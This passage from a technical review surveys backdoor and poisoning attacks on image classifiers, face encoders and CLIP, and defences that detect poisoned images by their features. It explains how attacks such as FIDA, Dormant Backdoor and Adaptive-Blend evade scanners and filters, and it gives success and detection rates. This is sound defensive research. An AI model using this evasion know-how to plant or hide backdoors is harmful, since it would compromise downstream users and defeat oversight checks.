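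FMBA probably transfers better because its generator learns from many more images and has to produce evidence for the target class that overrides the features of other classes. Different networks are likely to respond to such evidence, as the 27% to 30% success on clean networks suggests. FMBA also depends less on where the surrogate places an image in feature space. When Yin and colleagues dropped the feature-distance objective in an attack on a CIFAR-10 VGG19, leaving only the objective of making the surrogate predict the right class, FSBA's success fell from 99.9% to 82.7%, but FMBA's fell only to 96.0%.

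ShadowPrint, the attack in Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Poison in the Well*, doesn't try to imitate the target class. Like the attack in *The Eminence in Shadow*, it uses a pattern that gives all triggered images nearly the same features in the surrogate. In an ordinary backdoor attack, training has to teach the network that triggered images belong together and also which label they carry. With ShadowPrint, only the label is left to learn. (The published formula minimises the similarity between triggered images, which would drive them apart. The text describes the opposite, so the sign is presumably a misprint.)

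Feng, Chen and colleagues claim success at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, which is five images in CIFAR-10. When the attacker used a ResNet-34 surrogate trained on some of the same data as the victim, a ResNet-18, the victim assigned 99.9% of triggered images to the target class in the dirty-label version and 96.2% in the clean-label version. The attacker doesn't need to see much of the training set. With access to a tenth of it, success rates on CIFAR-10 ranged from 93.3% to 99.8%, and with a fifth they were at least 99.7%.

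When the surrogate was trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 91.3% for a ResNet-18 and 85.9% for a VGG network. On TinyImageNet it was 100% for both. The higher success on TinyImageNet is surprising, because CIFAR-100 is more similar to CIFAR-10. All the surrogates and victims were convolutional networks from two families, so the results don't show whether the attack transfers to a vision transformer, where FSBA had trouble.

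With only five poisoned images, it matters whether the pattern could work without them. A pattern that packs all images together in an unpoisoned network still sends them to some class, and if that class happened to be the target, the attack would succeed without any poison. Feng, Chen and colleagues report no test on an unpoisoned model. The trigger also can't be very faint. Success on CIFAR-10 was at least 99.1% when the pattern made up a fifth of the image, but only 20.0% to 56.8% when it made up a tenth. One would expect this from Seddik and Seddik's theory, in which an attacker who uses less poison needs a stronger trigger.

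The claim that clean accuracy hardly changes holds for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not for TinyImageNet, where a ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 50.8% to about 46%. The drop was no larger at five times the poisoning rate. This suggests that the poison was not the only difference between the clean and backdoored models, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

### Penalising the difference in features

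An attacker who controls training doesn't have to guess how the victim's network will respond. The training objective can include the features directly:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{trigger}} + \lambda D$$

The first term rewards correct predictions on clean images, and the second rewards predicting the target label on triggered ones. $D$ measures how far the features of triggered images are from those of clean images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this distance.

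The effect of the penalty $D$ depends on which clean features it uses for comparison. If $D$ compares a dog image containing the trigger with the same image without it, the penalty works against the backdoor, because the prediction can change only if the trigger moves the image far enough in feature space. If $D$ instead compares the triggered image with the average features of trucks, the target class, reducing the penalty also helps the backdoor, at least in the penultimate layer. Past work includes both versions.

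*DEFEAT* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, CVPR 2022) argues that two 2020 attacks that constrained features, adversarial backdoor embedding and DFST, can make the poisoned images easier to see. DEFEAT uses one faint noise pattern for all images. It attaches small extra classifiers, trained on clean images, to some of the network's later layers, and adds a penalty that grows when these classifiers give different answers for an image with and without the pattern. The extra classifiers should therefore still label a dog image with the pattern as a dog, while the network's real output is "truck". This is possible only if the pattern changes the features in ways that the extra classifiers don't detect.

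Zhao and colleagues report that DEFEAT, with 10% of the training images poisoned, succeeded at least 98.7% of the time for three networks on each of three datasets. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. They also tried to repair the network by retraining it on clean images under the guidance of a second network. DEFEAT still succeeded on 80.0% of triggered images afterward, while none of the five older attacks they re-ran exceeded 36.1%. One of the five was DFST, which had succeeded at least 98.1% of the time before the repair, so its high success rate was reproduced by researchers proposing a competing attack.

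It isn't clear how much of DEFEAT's resilience comes from the penalty, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test a version without it. They report that putting more weight on clean images weakened the attack and putting more on poisoned images lowered clean accuracy. However, the penalty and the attack term shared one weight, so these results don't show how the penalty alone affected either one. They also designed the noise pattern to fool the network before any poisoning, which might explain some of the resilience.

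Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, used the second version, penalizing the squared distance between a triggered image's features and the average features of clean images in the target class. A generator changes a few pixel values in each image by 1 on the 0–255 scale. It changed 0.7% of the values on GTSRB and 2.1% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, although the abstract says less than 1%. The attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of triggered images on both datasets.

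Zhong and colleagues tested the attack without the penalty against pruning, a defence that removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. On CelebA, pruning 504 neurons cut the attack's success rate to 23.5%, while clean accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points. With the penalty, pruning could not remove the backdoor without also damaging clean accuracy. This makes sense because pruning easily removes a backdoor that relies on otherwise inactive neurons, but a triggered image with the features of a real target image uses the same neurons as that image.

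Making the feature penalty up to about three times stronger gave similar results, so in this range hiding the features had little effect on the attack. The attacker did have to trade success against hiding the trigger in the image. When Zhong and colleagues penalised pixel changes too heavily, the network failed to learn the backdoor. When they dropped that penalty, the generator changed nearly half of the pixels, and a frequency-based detector caught more than 90% of the triggered images.

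Hiding a backdoor may reduce clean accuracy more when the detector examines more than the penultimate layer. In Jebreel and colleagues' test, a penalty strong enough to defeat their layer-wise detector also lowered clean accuracy noticeably. Attackers who can only poison the data can't add such a penalty, although Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch are designed to have a similar effect through the data alone.

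### One extractor, many classifiers

Almost half of the people in Grosse and colleagues' survey fine-tune models they got from someone else. A supplier who plants a backdoor in such a model doesn't know which classes its users will choose, but can decide where in feature space triggered images end up. *BadBone* (2026) describes an earlier attack of this kind, in which the extractor gives triggered images features similar to those of images from the target class, such as trucks. When a user trains a small classifier on top of the extractor with clean, correctly labeled images, the classifier learns to associate that region of feature space with trucks, so it classifies triggered images as trucks too.

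*FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to face encoders, which are feature extractors trained on unlabelled photographs of faces. The attacker has a clean encoder, a collection of face photographs and a few reference faces with the target attribute. The triggers are digitally drawn thicker eyebrows, red lips, glasses and a beard. The attacker trains the encoder to give triggered faces features close to those of the reference faces, while keeping the features of ordinary faces as they were.

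Adding random noise to a triggered image often hardly changes its features, so filters such as SymND treat unusual stability as a sign of a trigger. FIDA's new element is meant to evade these filters by training the encoder so that noise changes a triggered face's features a lot.

In Chen, Yin and colleagues' tests, the eyebrow trigger had a success rate of 99.8% on classifiers for race, 99.1% for emotion and 99.9% for age. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.3 percentage points of a clean encoder's. Encoders trained on a second face collection had success rates of at least 97.4%, but accuracy on emotions fell from 71.5% to 65.5%, which seems too large a loss to call negligible, as the paper does.

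With the second collection, the attack never produced the target emotion when the noise objective was removed, although it had succeeded 97.8% of the time with the first. The paper doesn't explain why. The user's classifier may have learned to label the reference faces as a different emotion. This could happen because the attacker controls which features the extractor produces for triggered faces, but the emotion the classifier assigns to those features depends on the user's training labels.

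The attack was less successful under other conditions. Success on race fell to 87.7% and 80.0% with two other ways of training the encoder, and to 84.7% with a VGG-16, whose clean accuracy was only 67.1%. The beard trigger succeeded 81.9% of the time. Strong blur and JPEG compression considerably weakened the eyebrow trigger, and none of the triggers was tested on a person wearing it in front of a camera. A further test used the encoder to search a photo collection for faces similar to a triggered one. A face from the target group appeared among the top five results 93.5% of the time with the FIDA encoder and 48.7% of the time with a clean one, so about half of that success would have occurred without the backdoor.

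Chen, Yin and colleagues re-ran three older encoder attacks on the race task. DRUPE succeeded on 97.1% of triggered faces, BadEncoder on 92.6% and GhostEncoder on 61.8%. These results support the general claim that a poisoned encoder can pass a backdoor on to a classifier. The results for FIDA itself still come from the researchers who developed it.

SymND cut the success rate on race from 99.7% to 1.2% when FIDA lacked the noise objective, but had no effect when FIDA included it. In every test of the full attack, the success rates before and after filtering agree to two decimal places for all three filters of this type. Any filter that wrongly flags a few percent of clean faces should also catch some triggered ones by chance. The paper doesn't report how many clean faces these filters flagged, so their thresholds may have been too lenient to flag anything.

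Other defences had some success against FIDA. DECREE, which looks for an unusually small trigger, narrowly missed it: it flags encoders that score below 0.10, and FIDA's score was 0.11. BARBIE flagged every FIDA encoder but also more than half of the clean ones. DeDe, which tries to reconstruct images from their features, caught 30.6% of triggered faces when set to flag 5% of clean ones.

### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

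In the FIDA tests, users left the encoder unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the encoder and tends to weaken an ordinary backdoor, as it did when Gu and colleagues retrained a U.S. sign classifier on Swedish signs. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an attack in which the supplied model ignores the trigger until the user's own fine-tuning activates the backdoor. Because the attacker cannot see the user's data, the attack uses public images to anticipate the effect of fine-tuning.

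Li, Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the attack should work on unfamiliar data. A large pretrained model represents a concept such as "dog" in much the same way across different photographs, so a trigger aimed at that part of feature space doesn't depend on one dataset. Most users also fine-tune with similar methods, which should change the weights in broadly similar ways. They present both as observations but don't measure either.

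The Dormant Backdoor attack used ImageNet to prepare a version of CLIP, a model trained on paired images and text. The researchers then fine-tuned it on five other datasets, covering objects, pets, flowers, food and scenes. The trigger succeeded less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards. When they re-ran BadNets on the same datasets, its success rate was at least 91% before fine-tuning and between 4.5% and 63.6% afterwards. With other models and fine-tuning methods, Dormant Backdoor still succeeded at least 94.1% of the time.

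But shared features can't be the whole explanation. The target in each test was the first class in the user's collection, which is a dish in the food collection and a breed in the pet collection. No single ImageNet concept corresponds to all of these targets, and the paper doesn't explain how a trigger designed without the user's classes leads the classifier to the right one.

Another test suggests that anticipating the fine-tuning mainly keeps the backdoor inactive until the model is fine-tuned. Without that step, the trigger succeeded 94.3% of the time after fine-tuning on the object collection, but also 85.0% of the time before it. The backdoor could therefore survive fine-tuning without being designed to, which is consistent with the idea that it relies on stable, shared features.

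*BadBone* describes a related attack on users who adapt a model by learning a small addition to the input (a prompt) instead of retraining the model. The backdoor needs both the user's prompt and the trigger. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, in one test the trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time before customisation, the same as in a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterwards. This attacker needs to know more, because the stand-in images have to resemble the user's task. In one case where they didn't, the trigger worked but the customised model was close to useless. The user also has to follow the supplier's advice on how the model's original classes match the new ones. This explains how the trigger reaches the right class, which *Dormant Backdoor* does not explain.

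### Scanning before customisation

Li, Wang and colleagues report that Dormant Backdoor passed seven defences, while BadNets and Blend failed all seven. They give only a pass or a fail for each, without scores or false-alarm rates. They explain the passes by saying that these defences rely on the backdoor already being active, which implies that they tested the model before fine-tuning. A scanner that looks for a strong response to some trigger will find little in a model where the trigger works less than 1% of the time. The scan result may be accurate for the model as supplied, but the user will fine-tune that model before deploying it.

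A dormant backdoor can apparently leave a detectable trace in the model's weights before its trigger works. Help Net Security reports that two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, flagged none of the six poisoned BadBone models they examined. A third, MNTD, gave the larger models a high probability of being poisoned but missed most of the smaller ones.

The scanner's task changes after customisation. Plots by Li, Wang and colleagues show triggered images scattered among their original classes before fine-tuning and gathered in one tight group afterwards. Many detectors look for such a group, and a user who has just fine-tuned a model also has clean images of the right classes for comparison. The seven passes don't show whether Dormant Backdoor would escape a scan after fine-tuning.

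## Can poisoned images be recognised by their features?

A company that trains its own classifier can examine the training images as well as the finished model. If the network gives poisoned images labelled "truck" different features from clean images with that label, the company can find the poisoned images, delete them and train again. Detectors that rely on this difference assume what is called latent separability. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, add that the images of a class with no poisoned images should form a single cluster, so a class that splits into two is suspicious.

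Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why the features of poisoned images separate from those of clean ones. To classify a dog as a truck, a network has to override everything in the picture that looks like a dog, so training may give the trigger an exceptionally strong signal that no clean image has. The network may also learn a shortcut, "trigger means truck", that uses none of the features by which it recognises real trucks. Both effects depend on what the training data lead the network to learn, so the separation is not inevitable.

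### One group or two?

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the idea that a backdoored network can give two images the same label for different reasons. It recognises a real truck by truck features, but calls the poisoned dog a truck because it detects dog features together with the trigger. Before it splits a class in two, the method compresses the features to fewer dimensions. It then applies k-means, an algorithm that chooses the groups so as to minimise

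$$\sum_i \lVert h(x_i) - c_{g(i)}\rVert^2$$

where $c_{g(i)}$ is the average of the group that contains image $i$. One group should hold the clean images and the other the poisoned ones.

K-means splits a class in two whether or not it contains poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the defender needs another rule to decide whether the split indicates poison. In their tests, Qi and colleagues deleted a group if it held less than 35% of the class. An alternative is the silhouette score, which compares each image's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The score is close to 1 when the groups are far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. Both rules assume that the poison causes the most prominent division within the class.

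SCAn first estimates the ordinary variation within classes, such as differences in lighting and pose, so that it can discount it. It assumes this variation has the same shape in every class, which lets it make the estimate from many classes together. It then fits two statistical models to each class, one in which the images scatter around a single centre and one in which they scatter around two. Its statistic measures how much better the second model fits.

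### The direction of greatest variance

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image a score instead of dividing the class into groups. They find the direction $v$ in feature space along which the images of a class vary most. With $\bar h$ as the average of the class, the score is

$$\tau_i = \big((h(x_i)-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes 1.5 times as many images as they think the attacker poisoned, starting with the highest scores, and then retrains the network. This requires a rough upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and it requires $v$ to point towards the poisoned images.

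An example shows when that happens. Suppose the trigger shifts an image's features by 4 standard deviations along a direction in which clean trucks have a variance of 1. Let $r$ be the share of the class that is poisoned. The poison moves the class average by $4r$, which leaves clean images $4r$ from the average and poisoned images $4(1-r)$ from it. The variance along the shift becomes

$$1 + (1-r)(4r)^2 + r\big(4(1-r)\big)^2 = 1 + 16\,r(1-r)$$

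Suppose also that clean trucks have a variance of 1.5 in some other direction, perhaps because their backgrounds differ. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the variance along the shift is 1.76, which is the largest, so the detector uses the right direction. At 0.3%, the variance along the shift is only 1.05, so the detector uses the direction in which backgrounds vary. It deletes real trucks with unusual backgrounds, while the poisoned images get ordinary scores. The detector switches to the wrong direction when the poisoned share falls below about 3.2%.

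Activation clustering does worse in this example. Separating the poisoned 5% from the rest would reduce the k-means sum by 0.76 per image. If the features follow a normal distribution, splitting the clean trucks in half by background would reduce it by $1.5 \times 2/\pi = 0.95$. The algorithm would therefore split the clean images instead, even at a poisoning rate where the variance reveals the attack.

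Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the averages of the clean and poisoned images are at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/r}$ apart, where $r$ is the fraction of images that are poisoned and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. This distance is about $11\sigma$ when 5% of the images are poisoned and $45\sigma$ when 0.3% are. The proof covers distributions of any shape, so the requirement is stricter than necessary in most cases. In the example, a shift of 4 is enough at 5%.

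Tran and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using triggers made of a single pixel or a small shape. They added poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of the target class, and in most cases the method left few or none of them. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean images. A defender therefore doesn't have to find every poisoned image. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to see whether greater natural variation would hide the poisoned images. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight tests with pets as the target class.

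Detecting poisoned images by their variance didn't work on raw pixels, even when the trigger was always in the same place. The network had to amplify the trigger before its variance stood out.

### Correcting for ordinary variation

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that the direction of greatest variance often failed to reveal the poisoned images. They put a single-pixel trigger on pictures of trucks and labelled them "deer". With 500 poisoned images, Tran and colleagues' method removed the backdoor. With 250, the attack still succeeded 88.0% of the time after retraining, although Tran and colleagues had mostly succeeded with that number in their own tests. The two teams used different pairs of classes and may have used different layers. With 125, the defence raised the attack's success rate on triggered images from 62.7% to 83.4%, which Hayase and colleagues attribute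 to the deletion of clean images.

SPECTRE rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the truck example, this reduces the variance due to backgrounds from 1.5 to 1, while the variance along the shift stays at 1.05 and becomes the largest. Whitening requires the defender to know the covariance of the clean images' features, which gives their variance in every direction.

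Whitening the features with the covariance of the whole class would hide the poison, because that covariance is computed from the poisoned images too. With 5% of the class poisoned, whitening would divide the variance along the shift by 1.76, leaving a variance of exactly 1 in every direction. SPECTRE therefore estimates the covariance with a robust method, which limits the influence of a small group of unusual points.

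Correcting the covariance may still not be enough when very few images are poisoned. In a class of 5,000 images, 0.3% is 15. If the layer has 64 features, chance alone would give clean, perfectly whitened data a variance of about 1.24 in some direction, which is more than 1.05. By a standard result on random matrices, the direction of greatest variance would begin to point towards the shift only if the shift exceeded about 6 standard deviations.

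SPECTRE first reduces the features to a smaller number of directions. The robust estimate has a mathematical guarantee if clean features follow a Gaussian distribution and the number of images is on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the share of poison. With 4,096 features and 5% poison, that means billions of images, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. Keeping too few directions may discard the one that contains the poison, and keeping too many makes the estimate unreliable. Hayase and colleagues choose the number automatically by running the detector with different numbers and keeping the one that makes the suspected images stand out most. This removed 98.2% of the poisoned images on average, while always keeping 20 directions removed 76.5% on average and none in the worst case.

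After whitening, SPECTRE gives an image with features $\tilde h$ the score

$$\tau = \frac{\tilde h^\top Q\,\tilde h}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert - 1}\right)$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened images. The matrix $Q$ gives more weight to directions in which the variance still exceeds 1. With $\alpha = 0$, the score depends only on an image's distance from the centre, and with a very large $\alpha$ it depends only on the single direction of greatest variance. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, which lets several suspicious directions contribute.

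The detector was tested without whitening, with whitening based on the ordinary covariance, and with whitening based on the robust covariance. Some attacks used several patterns, but only one on each training image, to spread the poisoned images over more directions in feature space.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Found without whitening | Found with ordinary covariance | Found with robust covariance |
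|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| Three different pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| Two wave patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two wave patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Clean-label with distorted images | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

Whitening with the ordinary covariance was enough to detect the clean-label attack, but it did worse than no whitening on one of the wave attacks. Only whitening with a robust covariance worked against every attack tested. This is strong evidence that the choice of statistic can determine whether a detector finds the poisoned images from the same network's features.

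SPECTRE was less reliable when *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on an attack against dataset distillation, which condenses a large training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE could separate poisoned from clean images for SVHN, a collection of house numbers, but not for CIFAR-10. For STL10, another collection of everyday objects, its accuracy was never above 50%.

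### Does a backdoor need separate features?

Qi and colleagues first confirmed that the features of poisoned images are commonly separated from those of clean images. They tested six existing attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20. Each attack used 150 relabelled or clean-label poisoned images, which is 0.3% of the training set but about 3% of the target class. SPECTRE found at least 96.4% of the poisoned images in every attack. It found 99.8% of them for IAD and all of them for SSBA, although both attacks use triggers that differ from image to image, which many classical tools struggle with according to Abbasi and colleagues.

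*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported an earlier exception. It tested Tran and colleagues' method on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images the method flagged were poisoned, whereas a random selection of 135 would have included about 17 poisoned images. The poisoned images must therefore have been closer to the class average than most clean images, at least in the direction the method examined.

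Qi and colleagues argue that the separation between the features of poisoned and clean images results from how attackers usually poison the data, and that a backdoor can work without it. Their two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch (earlier called Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch), each weaken the separation in two ways.

The first is to train on some triggered images with correct labels. To fit all the labels, the network has to use the rest of the image as well as the trigger, which mixes the backdoor's features with those of the ordinary task.

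The triggers in the training images are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses at test time. The variety keeps the poisoned images from clustering in feature space. The stronger test-time trigger compensates for the triggered training images with correct labels, which would otherwise make the network ignore the trigger too often.

The table gives the share of relabelled images that each detector found, with two ordinary attacks for comparison.

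| Attack | Success without a defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

Qi and colleagues trained each network with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops) and reported whichever result was better for the defender. The backdoored networks' accuracy on clean images was within half a percentage point of a clean model's. For Blend, though, hiding the features made the attack less effective, and the adaptive version succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often than the standard one.

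Adaptive-Patch and BadNets use different patches, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the correctly labelled images. Qi and colleagues tested that effect by using Adaptive-Patch's patches without those images. SPECTRE then found 94.7% of the poison, compared with none when the correctly labelled images were included. For Adaptive-Blend, leaving them out raised SPECTRE's detection rate from 6.9% to 67.3%. Keeping them but using the same trigger in training and at test time raised it from 6.9% to 28.0% and reduced the attack's success rate to 52.1%.

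Using fewer poisoned images was not enough on its own to avoid detection. When ordinary Blend attacks used only 50, SPECTRE still found 84.0% of them. Using too many, however, made the adaptive attacks' poisoned images easier to recognise. With 1,000 relabelled images, the trigger was so common that the network still learned a strong signal for it.

The detectors also failed on some ordinary attacks. On GTSRB's traffic signs, SPECTRE found none of the poison from Blend or IAD. Spectral signatures found 70.9% of Blend's and 96.2% of IAD's, but deleted 17.8% of the clean images. SPECTRE may have chosen the wrong class, because Qi and colleagues had it delete images only from the class with the highest score, while spectral signatures deleted some from every class. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, activation clustering and SCAn found no poison from either of the ordinary attacks tested, so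 when an adaptive attack evades one of these detectors there, its disguise is not necessarily the reason.

These results refute the claim that a successful backdoor must produce clusters that current detectors can find. But when Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier with images labelled as poisoned or clean, it still detected a difference between the features of the two groups, though a much smaller one than for ordinary attacks. A defender doesn't have those labels and has to guess which of many small differences matters, much as one would expect from Khaddaj and colleagues' argument.

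### Looking beyond a class's own features

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, test a trained model for a backdoor and try to identify its target class. Their method doesn't identify poisoned training images. It needs a few clean images of each class, usually ten, but no access to the training data.

For each class, many detectors of backdoored models search for an input or trigger that produces strong evidence for that class. They raise an alarm if one class gives an unusually extreme result. A class with very distinctive natural features can also give an extreme result, which may cause a false alarm or hide the real target class. Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) therefore penalises the use of the class's natural features during the search.

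A linear classifier shows why it could help to search for backdoors only in directions at right angles to a class's natural features. The highest score that an input of length one can get for a class is the length of the class's weight vector. Suppose that "ship" has a weight vector of length 5, all of it from natural features. "Truck" has a natural part of length 3 and a backdoor part of length 3 at right angles to it, for a total length of $\sqrt{9+9} \approx 4.2$. An ordinary search would rank "ship" as more suspicious. With the restricted search, "ship" scores 0 and "truck" scores 3.

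In a deep network, Yang and colleagues first learn a mask $m_t$ for each class $t$. It selects the features that the network needs to recognise clean images of that class. For a candidate input $z$, the penalty is

$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t} \max\big(0,\ \cos\big(h(z),\, m_t\odot h(x)\big)\big)$$

where $D_t$ is the set of clean images of the class. It is high when the candidate's features point in the same direction as the class's natural ones. The features come from the last convolutional layer. The penalty discourages natural features without forbidding them, so the guarantee from the linear example doesn't carry over.

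CSO assumes that the trigger's features overlap little with the target class's own. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured the same kind of similarity for triggered images of other classes at four depths. The table also gives the similarity at layer 17 for clean images of the target class and for images of other classes without the trigger. (They don't name the layer for the latter, but its reference values match those of layer 17.)

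| Attack | Triggered, layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 13 | Layer 17 | Clean target class, layer 17 | Other classes without trigger, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Faint chessboard | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| One pixel | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Blended patch | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
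| WaNet | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| IAD | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Clean-label with distorted images | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| BppAttack | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

Yang and colleagues report that the overlap is smaller in the deeper layers for most attacks, with IAD and BppAttack as exceptions. WaNet only partly fits this pattern, since its overlap rises until layer 13 and then falls. By the measure in the last column, the trigger doesn't make an image any more similar to the target class in six attacks. In IAD and BppAttack, it more than doubles the similarity, so these triggers seem to produce some of the target class's own features.

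Yang and colleagues added CSO to MMBD, a detector based on the largest lead one class can have over all others, and tested it on attacks with very little poison. The improvement varied by attack. On CIFAR-10, when the trigger affected every class, adding CSO raised the share of trials in which the attack and its target were identified from 0% to 36% for BppAttack and from 76% to 84% for IAD. When the trigger affected only one source class, CSO raised the detection of BadNets from 66% to 96%. It also raised the share of clean models classified correctly from 86% to 96%. Each percentage comes from 50 trials, with five runs on each of only ten models, so small differences mean little.

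### Can an attacker overcome this defence?

When Yang and colleagues tested MMBD with CSO on Adaptive-Blend, it detected the backdoor and its target in 98% of trials. This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' results because the two defences detect different things. Poisoned images can be hard to distinguish from real trucks even when the finished model has a direction that produces an exceptionally large lead for "truck". Yang and colleagues' version of the attack also succeeded on 90.6% of triggered images, compared with 76.5% in the original, which may have made the backdoor easier to find. It's unclear how much CSO contributed, because they give no result for MMBD without it on this attack.

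They also designed an attack against CSO's assumption, with "dog" as the target class and pieces of a dog's face as the trigger. At the strongest setting, the overlap reached 0.64, almost the same as the 0.67 for real dogs, but detection fell only from 100% to 90%. This is good for the defender but fits less well with the explanation of why CSO works. BppAttack had a similar overlap, 0.63 compared with 0.73, and mostly escaped detection when little of the training data was poisoned. With 10% poisoned, detection rose to 88%. The amount of poison therefore matters as well as the overlap, and the dog-face tests don't separate the two effects.

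CSO did worse against a simpler change, in which Yang and colleagues took a one-to-one BadNets attack and added correctly labelled triggered images from other classes, which Qi and colleagues had also used. CSO's detection rate fell from 96% without these images to 70% when there were as many of them as relabelled images, and to 46% when there were three times as many. In the last case, the attack still succeeded on 88.9% of triggered images. CSO also did worse against attackers who controlled training, detecting 40% of backdoors trained to give triggered and clean images indistinguishable features and 60% of those from the encoder attack DRUPE. MMBD alone detected 0% and 4%, respectively.

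### Which network should compute the features?

Tran, Hayase, Qi and their colleagues all computed features with a network trained on the suspicious data. The main advantage of this network is that it has learned the trigger, so it can turn one altered pixel into a large difference in features and can expose clean-label poison as well as mislabelled images. But whoever poisoned the data has also influenced the features, and the Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch attacks exploit this.

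The architecture of the suspect model also affects how well its features distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks on CIFAR-10 with three networks and found that spectral signatures detected far more poisoned images in one network than in the other two.

| Network | Adaptive-Blend found | Adaptive-Patch found |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| VGG-16 | 59.3% | 53.3% |
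| MobileNetV2 | 3.3% | 2.7% |

SPECTRE, which did better on ordinary attacks, found none of the poisoned images in VGG-16 or MobileNetV2. The number of penultimate-layer features doesn't explain the pattern, since VGG-16 has 512, between ResNet-20's 64 and MobileNetV2's 1,280. A defender could train a second architecture on the same data and compare the results, but a favourable result on one network is little evidence that this would work in general.

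A defender could also extract features with a network trained without labels, such as one that learns to match two altered copies of the same photograph. A dog relabelled "truck" should then keep the features of a dog, so the defender can look for images whose neighbours in feature space mostly carry another label. This should work for dirty-label attacks whatever the trigger looks like. It should also weaken Adaptive-Blend's disguise, because the correctly labelled images influence the network only through their labels. However, the check would also flag accidental labelling mistakes, and it would miss clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images have correct labels. A conspicuous trigger might also become a feature, since the network can use any regular pattern to match two copies of an image.

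An outside pretrained network should expose wrong labels in the same way, and someone who poisoned only the company's data can't have influenced it. But it may not respond to the trigger at all. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives some idea of what happens when a network hasn't learned a trigger from poisoned data. The paper used detectors to find triggers that fool ordinary models, then tested whether activation clustering could distinguish sets of clean images from sets that also contained triggered ones. The silhouette scores of the two kinds of set overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher, so misclassification alone was not enough to produce separate clusters.

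Some triggers affect networks that were not trained on poisoned images. Yin and colleagues' FMBA triggers fooled two clean networks more than a quarter of the time, so an outside network would probably place some of those images near the target class. This would help the attacker when an image is wrongly labelled, because its features would match the false label. The outside network may also have a backdoor, as FIDA's poisoned face encoders show.

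Features from an outside network could be more useful when the model is running. If an image of a dog contains the trigger, the outside network should still classify it as a dog while the suspect network classifies it as a truck, whether the attacker used wrong or correct labels. But every ordinary disagreement between the networks would cause a false alarm, so the outside network has to be accurate on the company's own classes. If it is that accurate, the company might do better to use it as the classifier.

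## Does hiding a backdoor in feature space hide it elsewhere?

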